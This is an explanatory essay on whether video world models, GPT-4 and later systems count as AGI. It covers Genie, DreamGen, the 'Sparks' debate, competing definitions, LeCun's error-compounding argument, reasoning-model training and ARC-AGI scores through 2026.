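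Given ten attempts at each 5-by-5 maze, Veo 3 found a valid route at least once for 78% of the mazes. Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier, did so for 14%. The improvement is large, but counting the best of ten attempts is generous, as it was in Scott Alexander's bet. A model that solves a maze in about one attempt in seven could reach 78%.

The video model also may not have solved every task itself. A language model rewrites the user's prompt before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledged that in some tasks the solution probably came from the language model. They found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve some of the main puzzles from the picture alone, which makes this explanation less likely for mazes.

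The study is good evidence that video generators learn skills nobody trained them for. That makes them more general than their makers' advertising clips suggest, but it doesn't settle whether they understand physics. A maze's walls never move, so finding a route through it requires no knowledge of weight, friction or force. Kang's networks and Veo 3 may also differ simply because Veo 3 was trained on far more kinds of scene, so fewer tasks are unfamiliar to it.

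### When the video responds to actions

An ordinary video generator decides for itself what everyone in the scene will do. An interactive model has to accept someone else's decision and show the consequences. The difference is easiest to see in what each one estimates:

- video generator: P(rest of the video | opening frame, caption)
- interactive model: P(next frame | earlier frames, action)

The interactive version is harder because it is difficult to tell from footage whether one thing causes another or the two merely occur together. People in videos usually open umbrellas when it is raining, so a model trained only on videos could reasonably predict rain whenever an umbrella opens. If a player opens one under a clear sky, the model should keep the sky clear, but its training data may contain few examples of this. A model trained on recordings also can't choose what to try, as a child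 does when testing such connections by playing with objects. Motamed and colleagues described this as a central argument against the idea that models can gain understanding through observation alone, although they were optimistic that predicting future frames could take models much further.

Most footage also lacks a record of the actions behind it. The first version of Google DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, solved this for platform games by inferring the actions from the pictures. One network summarised the change between successive frames as one of eight codes, and another had to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. The codes came to correspond to actions such as jumping or moving left, so a player could choose a code and see the result.

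Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary video generator should be called a "world model". *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) traces the term to systems where a model and an agent work in a loop, so that the agent can use the model's predictions to practise before acting in reality. Video generators don't work this way. It also isn't clear whether an apple falls in a generated video because the model has learned about gravity or because the prompt mentioned a falling apple.

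Others use the term more broadly. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a physical world model as a digital engine that uses comprehensive knowledge of the world to simulate it according to physical laws, and treats video generation as a direct route to building one. That definition doesn't require an agent, but it sets a demanding standard for physics that current generators don't meet. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, they capture regularities, such as objects generally falling, without enforcing the laws behind them. (People can catch a ball without calculating its momentum, so useful understanding may not require exact laws.) The survey leaves open whether passively watching video can ever be enough.

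### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, lets a user type a description of a world and then walk around in it. It generates 24 frames a second, each based on the user's latest action and the earlier frames. If the user turns away from some trees and comes back a minute later, the model has to find the relevant earlier frames to draw the same trees again.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) said in *Genie 3* that the program's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. They called this consistency an emergent capability because the program doesn't build a three-dimensional model of the scene. They also noted that generating continuously is harder than making a whole video at once, because small errors accumulate.

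Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 and opened it to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 18 November. It has more realistic pictures and better collisions and human movement than Genie 3, along with sound and characters who can hold a conversation. Users can change the weather or add a person while exploring. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3.

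Sources differ on how long a user can explore. Google DeepMind's announcement page, *Genie 4*, advertises a few minutes of continuous interaction, but Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), citing the official model page, reported a limit of about one minute at the public launch. By then, Genie 3 users could explore for up to three minutes.

Google DeepMind also admits that details and objects can change or drift, particularly in long sessions, after several complicated edits or when the user moves around. Genie 4 still has trouble with several characters acting at once, real places, legible text and accurate sound. Mynavi News also lists delays in camera control and complex physical interactions. A cup that disappears while out of view may not bother a player, but it would be a serious fault in a world used to train a robot to find cups.

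The company wrote in its blog post on Genie 4 that "Understanding and simulating the world is a crucial aspect of building AGI". This could mean that a general intelligence needs an internal model of its surroundings to predict what its actions will do. LeCun would agree, though he would not build the model from pixels. But Genie 4 uses Google's Gemini models to interpret the user's instructions and help keep the simulated world coherent, so its successes don't clearly show that a network can learn how the world works from video alone.

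The claim could also mean that generated worlds can be used to train other systems. Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models a stepping stone to AGI because agents could practise in an unlimited variety of environments. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objected that an agent trained on inaccurate physics might become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation. This is a reasonable worry, and researchers can test it by training an agent in a generated world and then letting it act in the real one.

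### Do robots trained on generated worlds do better in real ones?

Google DeepMind has not reported such a test in its announcements of Genie 3 or Genie 4. For Genie 3, it placed its game-playing agent SIMA in several generated worlds and gave it goals to reach. Genie 3 didn't receive the goals, so it couldn't simply show the agent succeeding. This demonstrated that an agent can act in these worlds, but not that it learned anything there it could use elsewhere.

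The robotics experiment with Genie 4 is even less direct evidence. A Gemini model divided a task into steps and sent them to Genie 4 as captions while the scene was running. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot played checkers. If the caption is an instruction to move a piece, Genie 4 can show the piece moving without calculating whether the robot's motors and fingers could move it. Similarly, the generated apple may fall only because the prompt specified that it would.

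Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares an owner with Google, adopted Genie 3 as the basis for a driving simulator in February 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. A simulator can present dangers that cars rarely meet, such as an animal on a motorway. Waymo's decision suggests that the technology is useful, but doesn't show how much it improves the cars' driving.

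A clearer result comes from Minecraft. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing, then let it practise only inside a model learned from those recordings. In the actual game, it found diamonds in 0.7% of attempts. That rate is low, but the task takes a very long series of actions, and the agent had never played the actual game. Its practice in the generated version carried over to the real one, though Minecraft's physics are much simpler than a kitchen's.

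The best evidence with a physical robot comes from DreamGen, a 2025 project led by Nvidia researchers. They adapted a video generator to recordings of a person steering a humanoid robot only to pick things up and put them down. The generator then made videos of the same robot doing other tasks, such as pouring or wiping. Another network estimated the robot's movements in each video, and the researchers trained the real robot's control program on the results.

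With the generated videos, the robot's success rate at new kinds of task rose from 11.2% to 43.2% in the place where the researchers had made the recordings, and from zero to 28.5% in places it had never seen. The robot still failed more often than it succeeded, and the tasks were short, but it could clearly do things it had not learned from the recordings of picking things up. The video generator must have learned something about pouring and wiping that was accurate enough for the robot to use.

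However, the robot learned by copying finished videos rather than by practising in a world that responded to its mistakes, as Google DeepMind proposes for Genie. Copying needs a plausible example of success, which video generators are good at producing. Practice is harder to support because the generator must show the right consequence for every clumsy movement the robot might try. DreamGen's success therefore doesn't show that practising in a generated world will work.

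For years, engineers have trained robots to walk in simulators with hand-programmed physics, and many of those robots then walked outdoors. Few people would take this as evidence that the simulators were a step toward AGI. Generated worlds could offer far more variety than these simulators, including things that are hard to program, such as crumpled clothes or a crowded street. If robots trained in generated worlds did better in real kitchens, that would show that the generated physics was accurate enough for training. It would be evidence of progress toward AGI only if the robots could also handle tasks and places unlike those in their training.

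## Was GPT-4 an early form of AGI?

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, claimed in March 2023 that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, was an early, still incomplete form of AGI. GPT-4 could attempt a wide enough range of tasks to meet definitions of AGI that require only breadth, but not those that also require it to work independently or to do most things as well as a capable adult.

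### Unicorns, eggs and one wrong digit

Bubeck's team tested GPT-4 for several months while OpenAI was still developing it. In a 2023 interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, he explained why they had mostly written their own questions instead of using benchmarks. Any published test might have been in GPT-4's training data. BIG-Bench's files even contained a hidden code meant to reveal whether a model had trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Most benchmarks were also too easy for the model, and tasks such as writing a film review have no single right answer.

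Exams for people have another drawback, because examiners take some abilities for granted. GPT-4 passed mock job interviews for programmers, and on Amazon's it scored higher than every human user of the practice website. Bubeck thought a headline about Amazon hiring GPT-4 would be misleading, since an interview doesn't check whether the candidate will remember today's work tomorrow. (He also called the model "absolutely superhuman at coding", which is hard to square with its rating in the bottom 5% on Codeforces.)

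Bubeck gave no precise definition of intelligence in the interview. He said people recognise it when they see it, and that he tested for it with difficult, creative questions whose answers weren't online. He also wanted the model to explain its answers and discuss them, which the search engines of the time couldn't do.

A drawing of a unicorn convinced Bubeck. He asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to write diagrams as code, and it produced a rough animal with a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had published a TikZ unicorn, and he said that further experiments confirmed this. According to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a May 2023 New York Times article in Khaleej Times, the team then deleted the code for the horn, and GPT-4 put a horn back when asked. A model that had memorised the whole drawing could also have done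 this, so the experiment depends on Bubeck's evidence that there was no drawing to memorise.

In another test, GPT-4 had to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on top of them. According to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*, the answer ended with the nail standing on the bottle cap, point upward. The arrangement is sensible, but GPT-4 explained that the sharp tip would stop the nail from rolling or sliding. A tip pointing into the air can't do that, and the flat head keeps the nail standing.

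The team also recorded clear failures, most of them in planning. In Bubeck's favourite example, GPT-4 had to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 to reach a specified total. To get 595, for instance, it would have to change the 3 to a 4. A person can find the answer by trying each digit in turn, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random and got it wrong.

It then made further mistakes to justify the first, which had become part of the text it was continuing. Bubeck considered this and the lack of planning very serious limitations, particularly in mathematics. He also said that GPT-4 could not yet produce new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that no one knew how to prove.

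### Why outsiders couldn't check the claim

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so readers had good reason to want independent confirmation, but they couldn't get it. The team had used an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to avoid offensive and false content, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. If an outsider repeated an experiment and GPT-4 failed, the difference between versions could always explain the failure.

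Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. He pointed out that the paper's introduction described its approach as subjective and informal. Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said they had chosen the word "sparks" partly to capture other researchers' imagination.

Bubeck had sound reasons to distrust benchmarks, as GPT-4's perfect score on old Codeforces problems and complete failure on recent ones suggested. But researchers can run controlled tests with new questions. One good drawing of a unicorn doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have succeeded at drawing other animals. To measure that, the team could have written 100 drawing tasks, decided in advance what counted as success and reported every result.

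In a commentary republished by Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He complained that the phrase "early (yet still incomplete)" was open to any interpretation, and asked whether it might also cover a calculator or Apple's assistant Siri. The comparison understates GPT-4's abilities, since a calculator can't attempt a question about law. But the phrase has no threshold, so no experiment could show that the claim was false.

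### Is breadth enough?

Two well-known computer scientists soon went further than Bubeck. In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig worked at Stanford. They listed five ways in which the models were general:

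- they could discuss any topic that people had written about online
- they could do many kinds of task, from translation to customer support
- some could handle images, sound or robot sensors as well as text
- they could converse in dozens of languages
- they could take on a new task from a description or a few examples

In their 2023 essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig admitted that the leading language models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong. But they argued that these models would later be recognised as the first examples of AGI, just as ENIAC, a computer from 1945, is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could run many kinds of program.

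The analogy works well for breadth but less well for reliability. A slow computer still gets the right answer eventually, while a language model that invents a court case hasn't done the legal research. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) made a similar objection in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI. They agreed that generality was crucial but wanted to measure performance as well.

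Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also made the testable claim that the models performed competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as it can be put into words and scored. This was an exaggeration in 2023, because GPT-4 did no better than guessing on a mathematics contest for school pupils.

They attributed much of the resistance to other motives, such as commitment to rival theories, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. They argued that an AGI doesn't have to be built in a particular way, for example with explicit symbols, as long as it passes a good test. That is a fair answer to critics who object to how the system is built, but not to those who say it fails the test.

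*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in a long history of premature announcements. Marcus's definition requires an AGI to be about as resourceful and reliable as a person. By that definition, the errors the two had conceded rule out GPT-4.

### How good does it have to be?

Morris and colleagues proposed a scale with five levels of performance:

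- Emerging: at least as good as an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: in the top 10% of skilled adults
- Exceptional: in the top 1%
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Morris and colleagues required a narrow system to reach a given level only at a particular task, but a general one to reach it at most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert but narrow because it drew better than most people. They rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" because it was Competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other things.

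The scale lets people discuss progress without agreeing on when AGI has been reached. But Morris and colleagues didn't say which tasks count or what share of them a system has to pass, and they offered no benchmark. The scale also treats generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality instead. At the fourth degree, according to their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a system can operate successfully in most human cognitive fields.

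OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a much higher bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-4 fell far short of this. It mostly acted only when prompted, and METR found that its success rate on software and research tasks was already down to half for tasks that take people a few minutes. Sam Altman's statement in January 2023 that OpenAI had no actual AGI was therefore consistent with that definition.

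Morris and colleagues placed OpenAI's threshold at their Exceptional level and thought their Competent level came closest to many other definitions. They also objected that some intelligent activities have no clear price, and that a system might be able to do a job that the law or customers wouldn't let it do.

### Learning and memory

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. He considers skill itself the wrong thing to measure because, with unlimited training data, developers can produce a highly skilled system that copes badly with anything new.

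GPT-4 looks inefficient by this standard. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train GPT-4, but GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 210 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 5,000 years to finish.

A defender could reply that GPT-4's training should count as prior knowledge, like the brain structure that people inherit. GPT-4 would then seem very efficient, because it could learn a new task from three examples in a prompt. But Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge as well as experience, so this reply doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 learns efficiently. The examples might only have helped it select a skill it had already learned. To find out, researchers need tasks unlike anything in the training data, which is the idea behind Chollet's ARC-AGI tests.

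*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares models with a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
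| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and 13 of those came from mathematics and reasoning. It received full marks for planning, the weakness that had worried Bubeck, but planning is worth only one point. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. Users can work around this by pasting earlier material into the prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient and say it won't work for tasks lasting weeks.

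The total depends on some debatable choices. The paper gives GPT-4 zero for vision and calls it unable to perceive images, although OpenAI had shown it explaining a photograph. The score seems to be for the text-only version that most people used in early 2023. But full marks for perception would have added only 4 points. Leaving out vision, hearing and speed would raise GPT-4 to 34% and GPT-5 to 63%, so no reasonable adjustment of this kind makes GPT-4 an AGI.

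It is less clear that the tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of rival definitions, argues that the tests' success with human subjects can't settle this. People who can repeat a list of numbers usually have other memory skills, but a language model might not. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that their total score could also mislead, since a system that scored 90 but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

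### Facts and words

A test can settle whether GPT-4 can solve a particular problem, but two people who accept every test result and still disagree about whether it was an AGI are disagreeing about what the term means.

| Definition | GPT-4's result | What is still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: broad general ability | Passes | Words: whether an unreliable generalist counts |
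| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | Passes | Words: whether the lowest level deserves the name |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Fails | Facts: how well it did on untested tasks. Words: how many tasks make up "most" |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | Fails | Very little |
| Chollet: efficient learning of new skills | Probably weak, but the definition sets no pass mark | Facts: how well it handled truly new tasks. Words: where to set the pass mark |
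| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's abilities | Fails, with 27% | Facts: whether the tests suit machines. Words: how to weight the abilities |

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agreed with Morris and colleagues about nearly all the facts, including the models' errors. Morris and colleagues placed the essay's claim at the "Emerging" level of their own scale. But that label leaves unclear whether an emerging AGI is already an AGI, and readers have interpreted it differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as Competent narrow AI and denied them any level of AGI. The first claim is true for some tasks, but the second is wrong, because they rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI.

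The disagreement about reasoning was more substantial. Bubeck said GPT-4 "really understands" what a unicorn is, whereas the psychologist Alison Gopnik told the New York Times it wasn't clear whether anything like human reasoning had produced its text. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 no points for reasoning about new problems. Their result makes Bubeck's conclusion look too strong, although a model can draw well and still fail deduction puzzles.

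### The "AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" as the company launched GPT-6 Astra, its new leading model. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him: "For me personally, I do think we're there".

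Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, attributed this view to OpenAI and set it beside the definition in the company's charter. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials. According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, Brockman avoided a reporter's question about whether OpenAI had now officially declared AGI, saying that AGI wasn't a sharply defined, measurable threshold and describing it as almost a spiritual concept. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term (Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* quotes both men).

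OpenAI's own figures don't show that Astra meets the charter's definition. On a test of operating a computer, it succeeded at 72.6% of tasks and took about 40 minutes for each, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. It scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating work with several steps. These results are impressive for a system that works largely alone, and far beyond what GPT-4 could do. But Astra failed more often than it succeeded on the last test, and the figures can't show that it outperforms people because they include no human scores. They also cover only work on a computer.

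Some of the replies showed how little people agreed on what AGI meant. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published two weeks after the launch, Agüera y Arcas said that AGI had arrived when models learned to use language. He thought the trouble was that many people now use the term to mean superhuman intelligence, or a machine with consciousness or a soul. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego had also argued in the journal Nature that AGI was already here, according to Erika Johnson of the university.

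Two researchers who had helped establish AGI as a field were less impressed. Ben Goertzel, who had tried Astra, said it only did faster what he could already do himself and lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach objected that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet, which is close to Chollet's view. The education writer Stefan Bauschard settled on "proto-AGI". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), he added that Brockman's claim about an era was hard to refute because people could judge it only in retrospect.

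### What happened to the standards of 2023?

Later models have met some of these standards. GPT-5's full marks suggest that simple planning is no longer a problem. Bubeck had also said that new mathematics would be unambiguous evidence of intelligence, and OpenAI says that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. That partly meets his standard, depending on how much of the work Astra did.

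Other standards for AGI have also shifted, some becoming stricter and others looser. Musser points out that researchers used to raise the threshold after each advance so that machines still fell short, while AI companies now try to remove it. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, said the main remaining gap was inventing new concepts. Most educated adults have never invented a scientific concept, so a definition that required this would demand more than ordinary human ability. OpenAI has moved towards a looser standard. It still has the definition in its charter, but its president now relies on a much looser idea of AGI, and its contracts no longer include the clause that depended on reaching it.

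*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the field should give up AGI as its goal, and Altman's remark suggests a similar view. Google DeepMind has continued trying to measure AGI. In May 2026, its researchers published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up to the levels of Morris and colleagues. The paper says that existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Until tests provide both, nobody can show whether Astra has reached the Competent level that GPT-4 missed.

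## Can the methods behind generative AI lead to AGI?

GPT-4 fell short of most definitions of AGI, but a later model built in much the same way might meet them. In 2022 and 2023 researchers disagreed about whether training larger transformers on more data could produce AGI, or whether the method lacked something essential. Results up to late 2026 suggest that critics were right that the method was incomplete, but probably wrong that it could not lead to AGI, because developers overcame several of its weaknesses by adding to it rather than replacing it.

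### The case for scale

In May 2022, days after DeepMind presented Gato, its network for 604 tasks, Nando de Freitas wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He meant that researchers had found the right kind of system and that solving the remaining problems of scale would produce AGI. His list of what remained included better memory, more kinds of media and innovative data, some of which needed new research and not just more chips.

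The empirical part of the case that these methods could lead to AGI was the scaling laws, which showed prediction error falling smoothly as models grew. Lower error doesn't obviously lead to reasoning, but in March 2023 OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever gave an example of how it might: to predict the next word well when the detective in a novel is about to name the culprit, a model has to work out who did it.

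The example shows that prediction can reward reasoning, but not how strongly. Very few tokens in ordinary text depend on solving a mystery, so getting them all right would barely lower a model's average error.

The history of AI also gave reasons to expect progress from scale. The computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued in 2019 that in chess, Go and speech recognition, general methods that could use more computation had eventually beaten programs built on human expertise. By early 2023, language models seemed to be repeating the pattern, since GPT-4 could solve problems that critics had used to show the limits of GPT-3.

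### The case against

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote in February 2023 that large language models were "an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He considered the models useful, but thought AGI would need systems that learn how the world works and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

One of his arguments compared a language model with a child. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in total. A large language model of the time learned from about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, and blind children learn to reason without sight. But text leaves out much of what people learn by handling objects, and robots still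 lack that knowledge.

LeCun also pointed out that a standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether that token is the word "the" or the "yes" or "no" that answers a hard question.

Gary Marcus's main complaints were that neural networks were unreliable and lacked reasoning. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that they were fine where a rough answer would do, but not where mistakes had serious consequences. He regarded scaling laws as observations that might stop holding, and noted that they measured prediction rather than comprehension. He proposed combining neural networks with explicit rules for manipulating symbols. A short program that adds by carrying digits works for numbers of any length, whereas GPT-3 got about nine in ten five-digit sums wrong.

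### Do small errors add up?

LeCun gave his complaint about reliability a mathematical form in a debate at New York University in March 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 500-token answer contains no errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

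A constant, independent error rate is unrealistic, since most tokens in an answer are easy and mistakes cluster at a few difficult points. If only ten of the 500 tokens have a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest are always right, the whole answer is right about 90% of the time.

But the formula's more important assumption is that one wrong token permanently ruins the answer. A language model can't delete what it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong and try again, and the user only needs the final answer to be right. Suppose the model corrects a fixed share of its errors without making new ones in the process.

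| Share of errors repaired | Errors left per token | 500-token answer correct | 5,000-token answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.7% | almost never |
| 50% | 0.5% | 8% | almost never |
| 90% | 0.1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 99.5% | 95% |

Correction therefore makes an answer of a given length much more reliable, but reliability still falls exponentially as answers get longer. A model that repairs 90% of its errors can write an answer ten times as long as one that repairs none before becoming equally unreliable. To take on longer and longer tasks, it has to keep getting better at finding its mistakes.

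A perfect checker makes the task much easier, especially if it can test parts of an answer. With LeCun's numbers, a model that wrote complete 500-token answers until one passed would need about 152 attempts, or 76,000 tokens. If the checker could test each 50-token piece before the model went on, about 61% of the pieces would pass on the first attempt, and the whole answer would take about 830 tokens.

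LeCun's argument still largely holds where no such checker exists. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems, without telling it which were wrong, and its score went down. A model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake, as GPT-4 did when it defended the wrong digit in Sébastien Bubeck's arithmetic test. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person.

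### What developers added

OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1, its first reasoning model, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method. The developers begin with an ordinary language model and a large set of problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers and programming tasks with tests. The model writes a group of answers to each problem. Each answer gets a reward, r, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the program compares it with the rest of the group:

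A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these scores.

The model can learn to reason without being shown how. In DeepSeek's experiment, its score on a difficult American school mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck earlier steps. It had learned some of the error correction that LeCun's formula leaves out, without a change to the network's design.

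Longer answers also address part of LeCun's objection about fixed computation. A transformer does the same amount of computation for each token, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it says "yes" does far more than one that says "yes" immediately. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with both the computation used in this training and the time allowed for each answer. On the 2024 version of the same exam, o1 scored 74% and GPT-4o 12%.

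It is less clear whether such training creates new abilities. Researchers at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that models without the extra training solved at least as many problems as models with it when given hundreds of attempts at each problem. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Nvidia researchers later reported that, after longer training, a model solved some problems the original had always failed. Both findings could be true, since the Nvidia group trained for much longer and on more varied tasks.

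Reasoning models can also catch errors without an outside program. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing several pages of ordinary prose. A model with a 1% error rate that never corrected its mistakes would have practically no chance of writing five correct proofs of that length.

Developers also gave models tools. In an agent, a program runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an instruction to run some code, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input before the model writes the next command. A failed test can reveal a mistake that the model would have missed when rereading its code. Working this way is probably a large part of why models have progressed from software tasks that take people minutes to ones that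 take many hours.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 around his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers help very little.

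ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses puzzles that often combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve all of the games. Even when a system solves a level, its score falls steeply if it takes more actions than people do. Under the launch rules, a system that took ten times as many actions as the human baseline on a level scored about 1% for it.

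| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, test version | December 2024 | 76%, or 88% with 172 times the computation |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, released version | April 2025 | 53% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, released version | April 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10% |
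| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% |

Success on the first two tests carried over poorly to the third. Gemini 3.1 Pro had just scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 77% on ARC-AGI-2, but it scored less than 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The steep scoring exaggerates the drop, but the model clearly couldn't explore an unfamiliar game efficiently. Its score on ARC-AGI-1 was therefore not proof of a general ability to learn.

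However, models needed about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, less than one year on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Practice may explain some of the speedup. OpenAI trained the test version of o3 on part of the public puzzle collection, and any developer can build similar puzzles and games that a program can grade. Still, the final puzzles are not public, so the models must have learned something that transfers to new examples of the same kind.

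Astra's two scores came from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the program a model needs to play a game. It passes the model the current screen, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play stays in its input. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, got 62.7% with its Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing a long input.

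The fair figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models is 62.7%, though the higher figure is also legitimate because a customer could use those features too. The 37-point difference suggests that much of what Astra still lacked was a good way to keep track of its discoveries. That resembles the weakness in long-term memory that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-4 and GPT-5, except that here ordinary software made up for it. OpenAI said that Astra saturated the test, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

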